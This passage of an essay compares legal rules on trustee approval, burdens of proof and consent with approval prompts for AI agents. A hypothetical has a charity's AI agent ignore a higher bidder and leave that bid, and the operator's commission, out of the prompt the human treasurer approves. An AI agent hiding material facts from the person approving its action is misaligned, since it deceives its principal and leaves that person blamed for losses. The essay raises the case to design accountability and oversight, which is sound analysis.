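Courts have disagreed about who must persuade whom when trustees refuse to give beneficiaries information. According to *From Bishops To Blessings*, the 2008 edition of *Lewin on Trusts* said the court would decide for itself whether beneficiaries should see a document, and the trustees would try to persuade it not to intervene. Mr Justice Briggs then held in *Breakspear v Ackland* that an English court would normally only review the trustees' refusal, and *Lewin* was revised.

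Jersey's Royal Court was reluctant to follow him in *In re Y Trust* (2014). It said that trustees might then withhold their reasons even from the court unless the beneficiary could first cast doubt on their fairness or honesty, and the beneficiary might need those reasons to do so. The court suggested treating the provision of information as a core obligation, on which judges should exercise their own discretion, but left the point for a case with full argument. Its worry seems right for review in general, because limited review after the event makes little sense if the decision-maker also controls the evidence.

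A trustee who has committed a breach can still ask the court to excuse him under section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925. He must show that he acted honestly and reasonably and ought fairly to be excused, both for the breach and for not asking the court first.

### Beddoe and the cost of going to court

Litigation costs have their own rule, which comes from *Re Beddoe*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1893. A trustee had defended a lawsuit without the court's permission, lost, and wanted the trust to pay. Trustees can normally recover properly incurred expenses. But Lord Justice Lindley held that when a trustee sues or defends without permission and loses, the trustee must show that the costs were proper. A barrister's favourable opinion helps the trustee but does not guarantee repayment.

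Lindley's reason was that asking a judge beforehand was easy and comparatively cheap. Trustees can now make a Beddoe application before they begin or defend a claim. They give the judge their lawyers' advice on the chances of success, an estimate of the costs and an account of what is at stake. If the judge permits the litigation and the trustees have disclosed everything relevant, the trust will ordinarily pay the costs even if they lose.

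For instance, the founder's daughter might sue to stop the sale, and the trustees would have to decide whether to spend £300,000 of scholarship money defending the claim. If they defended it without first seeking approval and lost, they could have to justify the bill or pay it themselves. Trustees can act without approval, but those who do have to defend the choice. The same arrangement could work for an AI agent where a ban on acting alone would be too strict, but only if getting approval is quick and takes little effort.

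### Voting rules: section 5 and section 2

The US Congress put both kinds of review into the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 5 applied mainly to states and counties, most of them in the South, that had used literacy tests or similar devices and had low voter registration or turnout. They could not change any voting rule, from an electoral map to the site of a polling station, until the US Attorney General or a federal court in Washington approved the change. The state or county had to prove that the change had neither the purpose nor the effect of discriminating by race. If the evidence conflicted, the Attorney General was supposed to object.

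Congress chose this because lawsuits had failed. Officials had often adopted a new discriminatory rule by the time voters defeated the old one in court. The Supreme Court upheld section 5 in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), saying that Congress could shift "the advantage of time and inertia" from the perpetrators of discrimination to its victims.

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the same court struck down the formula that decided which places needed clearance, because the formula relied on data from the 1960s and 1970s. Section 5 remains law, but without a formula it applies to almost nobody. Chief Justice Roberts noted that the Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in Section 5's first decade, but to only 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed the Act in 2006. Justice Ginsburg replied in dissent that the procedure had deterred discrimination. A low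 refusal rate can mean either that there is little left to prevent or that the procedure deters bad proposals, so it alone doesn't show that an approval system is useless.

Under Section 2, by contrast, which applies nationwide, a new rule normally takes effect and a challenger has to prove in court that it is unlawful. Congress amended the section in 1982 so that challengers could win by showing discriminatory results, without proving intent. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), they first had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonable district, that its members voted together, and that the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat the minority's preferred candidates.

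The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) made the challenger's task much harder. The court held, by six votes to three, that a state breaks section 2 of the Voting Rights Act only if the evidence strongly suggests that it meant to disadvantage minority voters because of their race. Challengers must now draw an alternative map without using race that meets all the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones. Their evidence on voting must also separate race from party loyalty, which is difficult where most Black voters support one party and most white voters the other.

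Justice Alito's majority opinion gave these reasons for the heavier burden: the Fifteenth Amendment, which section 2 enforces, forbids only intentional discrimination; party politicians can present an ordinary complaint about losing seats as a complaint about race; and computers now make it easy to find an alternative map if one exists. Justice Kagan wrote in dissent that the ruling left section 2 "all but a dead letter". Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court’s voting rights decision set to prompt further redistricting in Texas* (2026) quotes Sarah Chen of the Texas Civil Rights Project, who expects challengers to need a "smoking gun" such as a legislator openly stating a racist motive. The point about computers is fair for maps, which anyone with the software can draw, but computers don't help much in proving motives, because the best evidence of those is in the legislators' own messages.

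Voters and advocacy groups have brought most section 2 cases, but the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit has held that only the Attorney General may sue. In May, the Supreme Court sent that case and one from Mississippi back to the lower courts without settling who may sue, according to WXXI News' *The Supreme Court avoids taking up a fight over Voting Rights Act* (2026).

Six Southern states redrew their congressional maps after *Callais*. In WashU's *Callais’ impact on voting rights extends beyond 2026 midterms* (2026), the election-law scholar Travis Crum says that Republicans failed to make the gains they wanted in four of the six, partly because Black turnout was so high. He thinks we can't know whether that turnout will last. High turnout gave voters some of the protection that courts no longer provide, but people whose money an AI agent has spent will seldom have a similar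 remedy.

### Delaware: approval that moves the burden

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has spent three decades adjusting how much an independent approval counts in a later lawsuit. The issue arises when a company's controlling shareholder is also the other party to a deal with it, for example when buying out the other shareholders. Courts have traditionally applied a test called entire fairness, which Redburn's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* describes as an exacting inquiry in which the defendant must prove that both the price and the process were fair.

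In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994), Delaware's Supreme Court held that approval by a committee of independent directors or a majority of the other shareholders could shift this burden, so that the challenger had to prove the deal was unfair. In that case, Alcatel controlled Lynch with 43.3% of its shares and wanted to buy the rest. It told the independent committee that if the committee refused its final offer, it would go directly to the shareholders at a lower price. The committee gave in. The court held that the burden stayed with Alcatel unless it could show that the committee had been able to bargain at arm's length.

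Twenty years later, *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (*MFW*) let controllers change the standard of review as well as the burden of proof. If they agreed from the start to make the deal conditional on approval by both an independent committee and the other shareholders, in a free and informed vote, the court would apply the business judgment rule. It would then leave the deal alone unless no rational person could have thought it fair to the company.

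A 2024 ruling, *In re Match Group*, extended the requirement for both approvals to other deals that give a controller a special benefit. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the uncertainty that followed. The legislature responded in March 2025 with a statute, SB 21. For most such deals, approval by either an independent committee or a vote of the other shareholders is now enough. A controller who wants to buy out the other shareholders and take the company private still needs both.

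Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a valid approval now protects the directors and the controlling shareholder from damages and from orders undoing or altering the deal.

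A challenger can still argue that the committee was uninformed or not really independent, but the same statute made that harder to prove. It strengthened the presumption that directors of listed companies are independent, and it limited the records that shareholders can inspect before suing, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The changes give approval a lot of weight while reducing outsiders' ability to check it. A company that runs AI agents would probably welcome similar rules, and its customers should be wary of them.

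### The challenger without the logs

An AI agent's logs record its run, including the instructions it received, the pages it read, the commands it sent and the text it produced. The operator (the company or other body that runs the agent) usually holds these logs, and the developer of the underlying model may hold more. A person who disputes the agent's action often has only the result. Britain's Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL) has complained of "huge evidential and disclosure difficulties" for claimants who must show a defect in software they cannot access, particularly before a lawsuit begins.

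The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) deals with that difficulty for some kinds of harm. The directive, known as the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) adds that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers, even when they supply the software as an online service.

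The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the evidence is half a million lines of logs, for example, the court can also require the defendant to present it in an easily understandable form.

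The court then presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use; or
- the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, particularly because of technical complexity, but shows that a defect is likely.

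The court can presume the causal link on the last ground too. It also presumes the link when the claimant has proved the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The reason for them, according to a passage of the directive quoted by National Law Review, is that manufacturers are "better informed than the injured person".

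The last item in the list is the most interesting for AI agents, but a claimant cannot win by showing complexity alone. In the invented example, only 6 of the 30 unclear sales were improper, so the lack of clarity would not by itself make impropriety likely. A court applying a similar rule would need further evidence of impropriety, such as a much higher offer that the agent had ignored. National courts will also have to decide how much showing that a defect is "likely" differs from ordinary proof.

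The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date set by a correction to the text in May. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, though Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a substantial modification or update may bring an old product under the new rules. Member states must write the directive into national law, and many were slow to do so. In June 2026, Jones Day counted ten countries with published drafts, and only Hungary had passed its law. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published draft in Ireland on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

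The directive would not help with the endowment even if the charity were in France. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. Neither a charity that sells shares too cheaply nor a student whose grant falls has suffered any of these. The directive also makes the manufacturer liable, while a charity that only uses the agent would not usually be liable.

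A second European law, the proposed AI Liability Directive, might have come closer. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for lawsuits in which the claimant says that somebody was at fault. It would have allowed courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Companies and charities could have used it where national law compensated their kind of loss. An investment agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, though, which would have limited the help. According to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026), the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, which leaves such claims to national law.

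English law is no easier for the challenger. SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* describes a draft legal statement that deals with economic loss mainly through negligence and false statements, where the claimant must ordinarily prove fault. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes to bring AI systems under Britain's strict liability rules, with a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027. Like the European directive, the strict liability rules mainly cover injury and damaged property.

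### Should the operator bear the burden?

The obvious reason to put the burden of proof on the operator is that it can settle more of the unclear cases than anyone else, and with less effort. It chose the agent, set its limits and can save its logs. Keeping those logs takes less work than the minutes a human trustee has to write, because software can record every message as it goes. If the operator loses whenever the record is missing, it also has a good reason to preserve the record.

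Even with complete logs, the operator may still be unable to explain why the agent preferred one offer to another. If the law required that explanation, putting the burden on the operator would in effect ban using the agent for anything important. Trust courts partly avoid this problem by asking whether a reasonable trustee could have reached the decision. The operator could answer a similar question with outside evidence, such as independent valuations and proof that the agent had approached other buyers, without accounting for every step in the software's reasoning.

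An agent that can easily assemble a persuasive file for a proper sale can do the same for an improper one. Placing the burden of proof on the applicant is useful only if the burden is harder to meet when the proposal is bad. The approver should therefore give more weight to evidence that the agent did not write or select, including logs kept by a separate system and valuations that come straight from the valuer.

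Hindsight also makes it harder to judge an action fairly afterwards. If the founder's company is worth £16 million two years after the sale, the £12 million price will look foolish, however sensible it was at the time. Many disappointing results would lead to claims against an operator that always bore the burden of proof. In the hundred proposals, the operator would have to pay in all 30 unclear cases, although it had done nothing wrong in 24 of them. It would presumably raise its prices or stop letting agents make difficult decisions, including ones that would have benefited the principal.

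Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the duty to produce evidence with the duty to persuade the court that the decision was right. An operator can have the first duty without the second. The operator should always have to produce the evidence, since nobody else can. If the developer holds the logs, as it may when a small charity uses a large company's software, the operator needs a contractual right to get them.

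Before an irreversible action, the agent and the people who propose the action should have to show that it is justified, provided that a wrong approval would do several times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Afterwards, anyone who challenges the action should ordinarily have to show that it was wrong, once they have the records. The operator should instead have to justify the action if the records are missing without a good excuse, or if the operator had a conflict of interest.

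Before the sale of the founder's stake, the agent would have to satisfy the board that £12 million was a reasonable price, and the board would refuse if the valuations left it in real doubt. If the board approved and the Attorney General later objected, the charity would hand over the logs and the Attorney General would have to show what was wrong with the decision. But if the logs were missing the week in which the agent negotiated the price, the charity would have to prove that the price was fair.

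## What protection does approval give, and to whom?

Suppose a judge approves the £12 million sale, the board sells, and two years later the Attorney General sues the board over it. The board's lawyers will cite the court's order in its defence. English judges disagree about why the order should stop the claim, and the reason affects how much of the claim it stops.

On the older account, the approval itself protects the trustees. They told a judge everything relevant and the judge found nothing wrong with their plan, so nobody can later call it a breach of trust. On the newer account, approval stops a later claim only through issue estoppel, the general rule that people who have argued a point in court and lost may not argue it again. A person who took no part in the approval hearing may therefore still be able to sue.

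### The sale of Blackpool Football Club

The newer account comes from a case about Blackpool Football Club. Denaxe, a company controlled by Owen Oyston, owned about 76% of the club, together with its stadium and training ground. In 2017 a court ordered Denaxe and Oyston to buy out a minority shareholder, VB, for £31.27 million. They paid less than a third of that. In February 2019 the court appointed two insolvency practitioners as receivers to take control of the club and its property and sell them to pay the debt.

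Snowden (2023) describes the sale in *Denaxe v Cooper*. The receivers wanted to sell everything together, because the stadium was worth little except as building land if no club played there, and without the stadium the club would lose its main source of income. Simon Sadler, a lifelong supporter, offered £8.2 million for the whole package, including VB's shares. A local businessman with an interest in a rival club offered £7.5 million for the property alone, and a Malaysian businessman offered £1. The receivers asked the court to approve the sale to Sadler.

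Oyston neither objected to the price nor accepted it. In his witness statement, he said that he had not commented on marketing and value, "as to which my rights are reserved". The receivers' solicitors wrote back that he should explain any objection, but he did not reply. His barrister argued that the receivers should say clearly if they wanted protection from negligence claims, so that the people affected could file evidence. Mr Justice Marcus Smith thought it inappropriate for Oyston to keep his points in reserve. He approved the sale on 5 June 2019 without deciding what the approval would protect the receivers from, saying that if "a degree of immunity follows, then so be it".

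That December, VB settled the rest of the dispute and Oyston regained control of Denaxe. The court released the receivers from all claims except any begun by 31 January 2020. Denaxe sued on 30 January, originally for more than £78 million. It argued that the receivers should have sold the properties separately, and relied on 2018 valuations of £25 million for the stadium and £1.5 million for the training ground.

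Mr Justice Fancourt struck out the claim. He reasoned that the court had approved a particular sale to a particular buyer at a particular price, so nobody affected could later say that the receivers should have sold differently. This applied whether the claimant called the mistake a breach of trust or negligence. His second reason was that Denaxe was abusing the court's process by raising an objection it should have raised in June 2019.

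This was awkward because the receivers had appointed the directors who ran Denaxe at the time of the hearing. Fancourt answered that Oyston would not have objected even if he had been in charge. Oyston had the valuations and had deliberately kept quiet because he did not want the club broken up. Without these obstacles, Fancourt would have let the claim go to trial, because the receivers did not appear to have considered any other way of selling.

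### Which issues did the judge decide?

The Court of Appeal agreed that the claim should fail, but disagreed with Fancourt's main reason. Snowden noted that none of the English cases cited involved a later lawsuit over an approved transaction. Judges had often said that approval prevents complaints, but only in passing.

One of those remarks was Snowden's own, from a 2016 case in which he had approved a settlement by the administrators of companies in the Nortel group. Fancourt had written that he could not imagine Snowden meant to leave the administrators open to negligence claims. Snowden replied that Fancourt was mistaken about what he had been thinking. The litigation was so complex, and the evidence so one-sided, that he could not have told whether the administrators might have got a slightly better deal. He had checked only that they were honest, rational and alert to their conflicts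 of interest.

He then asked which rule of law blocks a later claim. English law has no separate doctrine of "immunity" for trustees, so the word must be shorthand for some other rule. He found two candidates. The first is issue estoppel, which applies when the first judge decided a point as a necessary step towards the result. It binds the parties to that case and anyone the law treats as being in their position. The second is abuse of process under *Henderson v Henderson* (1843), where a party brings up later what it could and should have raised the first time. This rule is more flexible because a court looks at all the circumstances, and showing that a party could have raised a point does not prove that it should have.

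To find out how far an approval protects a trustee, a court therefore has to compare the issues that the approving judge decided with the issues that the new claim depends on. If the judge decided only that the trustees were acting honestly and rationally, their opponents at the hearing cannot later claim that they were dishonest or irrational, but might still claim that they were careless. A judge asked to decide in advance whether the trustees had taken proper care would ordinarily want documents, expert evidence or cross-examination, and might well prefer to leave the question for a trial.

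A rational decision can easily be careless. Accepting £12 million for the founder's stake is rational if the valuers' range is £11 million to £14 million. But suppose the valuers forgot a £3 million warehouse, and anyone who compared their report with the company's accounts would have noticed. A judge who approved the sale as reasonable on the evidence would not have decided whether the board read the accounts. On Snowden's reasoning, the Attorney General could probably still sue over the warehouse, unless a court thought he should have raised it at the approval hearing.

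Denaxe lost because it should have made its objection before the sale, so the court did not need to rely on issue estoppel. Stevens & Bolton's *Does a receiver benefit from immunity from claims arising from the disposal* (2023) reports that the court also set out the basis for protection when it dismissed the claim.

Mondaq's *Trustee and officeholder approval applications res judicata and protection from future claims* sums up the position by quoting a description of the court as "not a sanctuary or bomb shelter". Cathro (2023), a barrister, warned that a trustee might now face a negligence claim over a transaction the court had approved, although he thought the decision's scope was far from clear.

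### The case for the older account

In the High Court's first Longleat judgment, in February 2026, Judge Matthews criticised the new account, under which a trustee's protection rests on issue estoppel or abuse of process. He said he had "looked in vain for any suggestion in the authorities before 2023" that it did.

The 1859 Act protected trustees whether or not anyone opposed them, and lawyers kept describing the protection in much the same way after Parliament repealed the Act. Sir Arthur Underhill's 1926 textbook said that trustees sought the court's sanction to "protect themselves from future charges of negligence and the like". This is particularly hard to reconcile with Snowden's account, since negligence is the claim it is most likely to leave open. In 1965 Lord Justice Harman said that such trustees "are protected by the court's order".

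Matthews also relied on the power to excuse an honest trustee, now in section 61 of the Trustee Act 1925. The power dates from 1896, a year after Lord Justice Lindley told a parliamentary committee that the courts had always treated trustees harshly, and that the only justification was that trustees could get protection by asking a judge. The statute expressly covers "omitting to obtain the directions of the court". Lindley later explained that, without those words, someone was sure to argue that the trustee ought to have applied to the court. That argument would have had little force if the court's approval did not protect the trustee.

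The court rules fit the older account too, because they still let trustees apply without naming any defendant. Cathro (2026), in *Cator v Thynn*, adds rule 19.10 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which Matthews did not mention. Under that rule, a judgment in a claim by or against trustees binds the beneficiaries even if they were not parties, unless a court orders otherwise. Snowden's account might fit this rule if the trustees are treated as standing in for the beneficiaries, but that would be strange when the beneficiaries' complaint is about the trustees.

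Matthews has the stronger historical case. But the history mostly shows that judges assumed approval was protective, and it gives little reason why approval should settle questions the judge never considered. Matthews also states the older rule quite modestly, saying that a trustee who made full disclosure should not be liable on a complaint that the decision lay "outside the range of possible decisions". That is close to Snowden's example of a judge who checks honesty and rationality. The two judges disagree more about who is bound. A beneficiary who never heard about the application may lose her claim on the older account but generally keeps it on the newer one.

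*Denaxe* remains binding in England until a higher court reconsiders it. Cathro knows of no offshore court that has followed it. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Cayman Islands have provisions that let a trustee seek the court's blessing without making everybody a party to the proceedings. Many of these provisions seem to derive from the 1859 Act.

### Who must be heard, and what must they see?

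Trustees who rely on the older account must above all tell the judge everything, because the people who would lose may not be in court. Matthews describes full disclosure as what trustees must give in return for protection. Trustees who rely on the newer account need opponents who can challenge them. If those opponents can ask for documents and choose their own arguments, he wrote, it is difficult to see why the trustees must also volunteer everything to the court. In the High Court's second Longleat judgment, in May, he still treated it as uncertain whether the duty of full disclosure had survived.

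Snowden evidently thought that it had. Even a judge who asks only about honesty and rationality, he said, must be satisfied that the trustees have put forward all the information relevant to those issues. Dropping the duty would be a mistake, because opponents can ask only for documents they suspect exist. The solicitor appointed to oppose the Longleat trustees never asked for more, and the receivers had chosen Denaxe's directors.

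In *John Michael Wythe & Ors v Andrea Zavos* (Fancourt, 2024), Fancourt became the first judge to apply the decision that had corrected him. The trustees of the Portman Estate wanted to move property and cash worth about £736 million from three partnerships into one company. Viscount Portman and his three sons, the main beneficiaries, all agreed. Andrea Zavos represented the Viscount's unborn descendants, who might become beneficiaries over the next 40 years or so.

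The trustees chose not to consult several relatives with small interests. Some would receive a fixed £5,000 when the Viscount died, and others had a 1/1012 share of the income from one fund. Advising them on such a complicated plan would have cost more than their views were likely to be worth. Fancourt accepted that the trustees did not have to join them as parties, but noted that after *Denaxe* "the protection may be more limited if beneficiaries are not joined". The trustees were willing to take that risk. They had spent two and a half years on the proposal, and he approved it after finding that they had made full disclosure.

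It was a sensible bargain, and it shows that under the newer rule trustees can either pay to bring in another group of beneficiaries or save the money and accept that the group might sue. The choice would be harder for the scholarship charity because, although each student has a small interest, like the Portman relatives, the students together are the reason the charity exists. The Attorney General could represent the charitable purpose at a hearing, which would cost far less than hearing from 150 students.

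Matthews worries that joining defendants and letting them file evidence will make approval too slow for urgent decisions, and that trustees will then not apply, or will not use powers they would once have used with confidence. The evidence is mixed. The Portman trustees waited almost six months from their claim to the hearing. The Blackpool receivers applied when the football club was running out of money and got approval in 26 days, with Oyston and VB both represented, so courts can evidently act faster in urgent cases. An AI agent, however, may want an answer within minutes, which is too little time to find an opponent and let her study the papers. On the newer account, an approval given that quickly would protect the applicant against very little.

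### Where the protection stops

The 1859 Act did not protect trustees who deliberately misled the judge, and no modern judge has suggested protecting them. Issue estoppel would not protect them either, because an English court can set aside a judgment obtained by fraud. The exceptions for honest omissions are narrower. Snowden cites a Supreme Court ruling that a party may sometimes reopen a decided issue to avoid injustice if circumstances have changed materially, but it is unclear whether this would cover a document that the trustees honestly forgot to disclose.

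A person whom nobody represented may also be free to sue. For instance, the Longleat order did not bind Lord Bath's younger son, because he was not a party. He had little reason to sue, since the trustees were trying to help him, but somebody whose share they had reduced would have a strong reason.

Approval also does not protect against losses caused by waiting for it. If the buyer of the founder's stake withdraws during a four-month application, the charity loses the sale, and someone may ask why the board did not apply sooner.

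A trustee left unprotected by one of these gaps can still ask the court to excuse him under section 61. He can't rely on this, because the court decides only after the loss, and judges expect more of trustees who charge for their services. Being excused also protects only the trustee. If the charity's sale raised £3 million too little and the court excuses the board, the scholarship fund is still £3 million short.

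### Consent by the people affected

Trustees can go to the beneficiaries for protection instead of a judge. A beneficiary may consent to an action, release the trustee from a claim, or ratify a transaction afterwards. Under section 1009 of America's Uniform Trust Code, the trustee is then not liable to that beneficiary for the breach, unless the trustee obtained her consent by improper conduct or she did not know her rights or the material facts about the breach when she consented. According to the drafters' comment, she must do something to show agreement, and failing to object is not enough.

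English law requires less legal knowledge from the beneficiary. In *Re Pauling's Settlement Trusts*, a case from the 1960s, Mr Justice Wilberforce said that a beneficiary who fully understands what he is agreeing to need not know that it is a breach of trust. The court asks whether it would be fair to let him sue after agreeing.

Agency law has a parallel rule in section 8.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency. Conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, such as taking a commission from the other side, is not a breach if the principal consents. When seeking consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly and disclose every material fact that it knows, has reason to know or should know would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The agent may leave out facts the principal has indicated he already knows or does not want to know. The consent must cover a specific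 act, or a specified type of act that the parties could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. The section does not deal with carelessness, so a principal who consents to the commission has not also consented to a badly negotiated price.

The Portman trustees sought consent properly. Fancourt records that they gave the main beneficiaries all the advice they had received, let them question the experts, and waited while the beneficiaries took advice of their own. Few people will do that much for a smaller decision, but the example shows what a court means by fully informed consent.

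### Would a click count?

These rules do not apply directly to a permission prompt, because software is not a trustee or a legal agent. They are still a good test of whether a click to approve should count for as much as a company may later want it to.

Imagine that the charity's AI agent sends the board's treasurer a prompt showing the buyer's name, the price of £12 million, and buttons to allow or refuse the signature. The treasurer, whom the board has authorised to decide, allows it. He does not know that a second bidder mentioned £13 million before the agent stopped answering its messages, or that the company operating the agent would earn a commission from the buyer. Both facts are material, so his approval would fail under section 1009 because he did not know them, and under section 8.06 because nobody had disclosed them.

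If the prompt had linked to a 300-page file with both facts on page 212, the two rules might give different answers. Protection under Section 1009 depends on what the beneficiary knew, and the treasurer still would not have known. Under Section 8.06 it depends on what the agent disclosed, so the operator could argue that everything had been disclosed, though burying a fact on page 212 is hardly fair dealing. The trust rule is better for software because an AI agent can produce a longer file with almost no effort, but the treasurer cannot read it any faster.

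A click can be enough for a simpler action. If a coding assistant asks to delete a folder, and the prompt lists the files and shows that no backup exists, the user knows nearly everything he needs to. A button that permits every future action of the same kind could also pass the agency rule if the kind is specific. For example, the board could agree in advance to trades in listed shares of up to £250,000. A button that allows the agent to do anything from now on would not specify a type of act. A prompt that lets the agent proceed after 60 seconds of silence would fail the drafters' test of an affirmative act.

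The treasurer's approval also can give up only claims that belong to the charity or to him. It may stop the charity from suing the operator, but it would not stop the Attorney General from complaining that the board had neglected its duties. Nor would it affect any claims the students have, because they have not consented to anything.

### Who is safe after the AI agent asks?

A trustee who asks a court to approve a decision is responsible for disclosure, and the approval protects the trustee. A disappointed beneficiary cannot sue the judge for approving the decision.

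An AI agent asks for approval but has no money at stake, so any protection goes to the company that developed or operates it. The person who approves may be the one at risk, either as an employee who can lose his job or as a user who will bear the loss. If there is a loss, the company can point out that a human made the final decision. This gives it something like a trustee's protection, though it may have told the human nothing but the price.

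Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named this pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators still took much of the blame. The treasurer who approved the sale would be in a similar position, because he too relied on a display that left out what he needed to know.

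A user's approval should sometimes protect the operator. A user who saw the valuations, the rival bid and the commission, and still chose to sell, should not be able to blame the operator because the price later rose. Operators would also have less reason to build informative prompts if approval gave them no protection.

Snowden's method offers a workable middle course, and it suits software better than trustees. A court could ask what the user was asked to approve, what he could see when he answered, and whether the later complaint is about that. The logs would show most of this exactly, whereas the court in *Denaxe* had to reconstruct it from a transcript and a judgment. The treasurer who clicked to allow a sale at £12 million decided, at most, that the charity should accept that price on the facts in front of him. The operator should remain answerable for whether the agent searched properly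 for other buyers, since the treasurer did not decide that.

Scholars disagree about how much of fiduciary law should apply to AI agents. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), reject legal personhood for AI agents and hold humans responsible for what the agents do. On that view, there is always a person or company that approval could protect, but a court must still decide which one. Lange would place fiduciary duties on the developer. A developer relying on a user's consent would then have to meet something like the disclosure rules above, which few permission prompts do.

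An older argument about internet companies bears on Lange's proposal. The legal scholar Jack Balkin suggested treating companies that collect personal data as fiduciaries for their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen, in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), objected that the directors of these companies already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with the users'. The objection is strongest where a company earns money by steering its users, as the charity's operator would if it took a commission from the buyer. It is weaker where users pay for the service and the company has no other stake in what the agent decides. Professional trustees also have shareholders, and courts deal with that conflict by keeping the duty of loyalty and forbidding undisclosed profits.

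Kolt's doubts are more practical. He finds agency law useful for identifying what can go wrong when someone acts for another, but questions whether its usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and that act at great speed and scale. Fear of liability is one such incentive, and a rule that software must ask before acting can replace it. But the rule alone cannot make the software, or the company behind it, tell the approver about the second bidder.

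## Who should give the approval: a court, an overseer or the principal?

If the charity's AI agent hid the bidder who mentioned £13 million, the treasurer would probably approve the sale at £12 million, and so would a judge. An investment expert who knows the industry might hear of the other bidder anyway. The company that operates the agent could find the bidder's messages in its logs within minutes, but it earns a commission if the sale goes through. Approvers differ in what they know, what they stand to gain, how long they take, what they cost and whether their answer binds anybody else, and none of them is best on every count.

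### Courts

A judge has no stake in the founder's shares and can approve a sale even when people object. Bedell Cristin's *From hospitality to hostility* (2025) describes a Jersey case in which three brothers fought over a family trust that owned a luxury hotel in the United States. The Royal Court approved the trustee's decision to sell the hotel.

Judges can also decide for people who cannot speak for themselves. Bedell Cristin's *You say tomato, I say tomato* (2025) explains that a Jersey court may agree to change a trust's terms on behalf of children and the unborn, but only if the change benefits them. Ogier's *Jersey Royal Court blesses the momentous decision of the representative* describes a 2021 case in which the court reviewed and approved a decision to settle claims against a trust, made by the court-appointed representative of minor and unborn beneficiaries. An investment expert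 or a software company could not normally bind children in either way.

Going to court for approval can be slow and expensive. Law Journals' *Howell & ors v Lees-Millais & ors* (2011) reports that trustees asked in December 2006 for permission to pursue several claims, including some for breach of trust. Three related beneficiaries opposed all of them except a negligence claim against solicitors. In July 2008 Mr Justice Lindsay allowed only the negligence claim and made clear that the trustees had been inappropriately partisan. The parties then fought over who should pay for the application.

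By the time the Court of Appeal dealt with those costs in 2011, the case had lasted about five years, taken up over 12 days of court time, produced more than 3,000 pages of evidence and cost the parties more than £1 million. *From Bishops To Blessings* quotes Lord Neuberger as saying that this "should never happen again". A bill that size would use up a twelfth of the price of the founder's stake. The money was not all wasted, though, because the application stopped partisan trustees from pursuing claims that a judge thought they should not bring.

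Other cases go faster. The Royal Court of Jersey took just over eight months, including a three-day hearing, to tell the company Erinvale that it should remain trustee of a family settlement. The receivers of Blackpool Football Club got their answer in 26 days, but even that is too long for most of what an AI agent does.

The expense at least keeps trivial questions out of court. *From Bishops To Blessings* adds that professional trustees are paid to make decisions and would lose the beneficiaries' confidence if they asked a judge about each one. Courts usually keep these cases anonymous, but may name a trustee who applies needlessly. Software has no reputation to lose, so somebody else would have to limit what an AI agent sends to a judge.

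Judges also know some subjects much better than others. The trustee in *In re F Charitable Trust* (2017) asked Jersey's Royal Court to approve a lawsuit over a substantial debt, and its counsel argued that the court should check only whether the decision was honest and rational. According to Mondaq, that is all the court checks for most decisions about private family trusts, because the trustee normally knows the family far better than any judge. But the court expected to form its own view about litigation, which judges know well.

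The Royal Court qualified its position slightly in 2025, in a case about whether a trustee should drop a lawsuit. Bedell Cristin's *Jersey Court refines its approach to Beddoe applications* (2025) reports that the court will examine decisions about litigation more closely than those about investments or family payments, but will still approve any decision within the reasonable range. This seems the better rule, because an approver who knows the subject can ask better questions without taking over the decision. Under this rule, a judge reviewing the charity's sale would probably ask searching questions about the daughter's threatened lawsuit and fairly few about how the valuers reached their figures.

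### Principals

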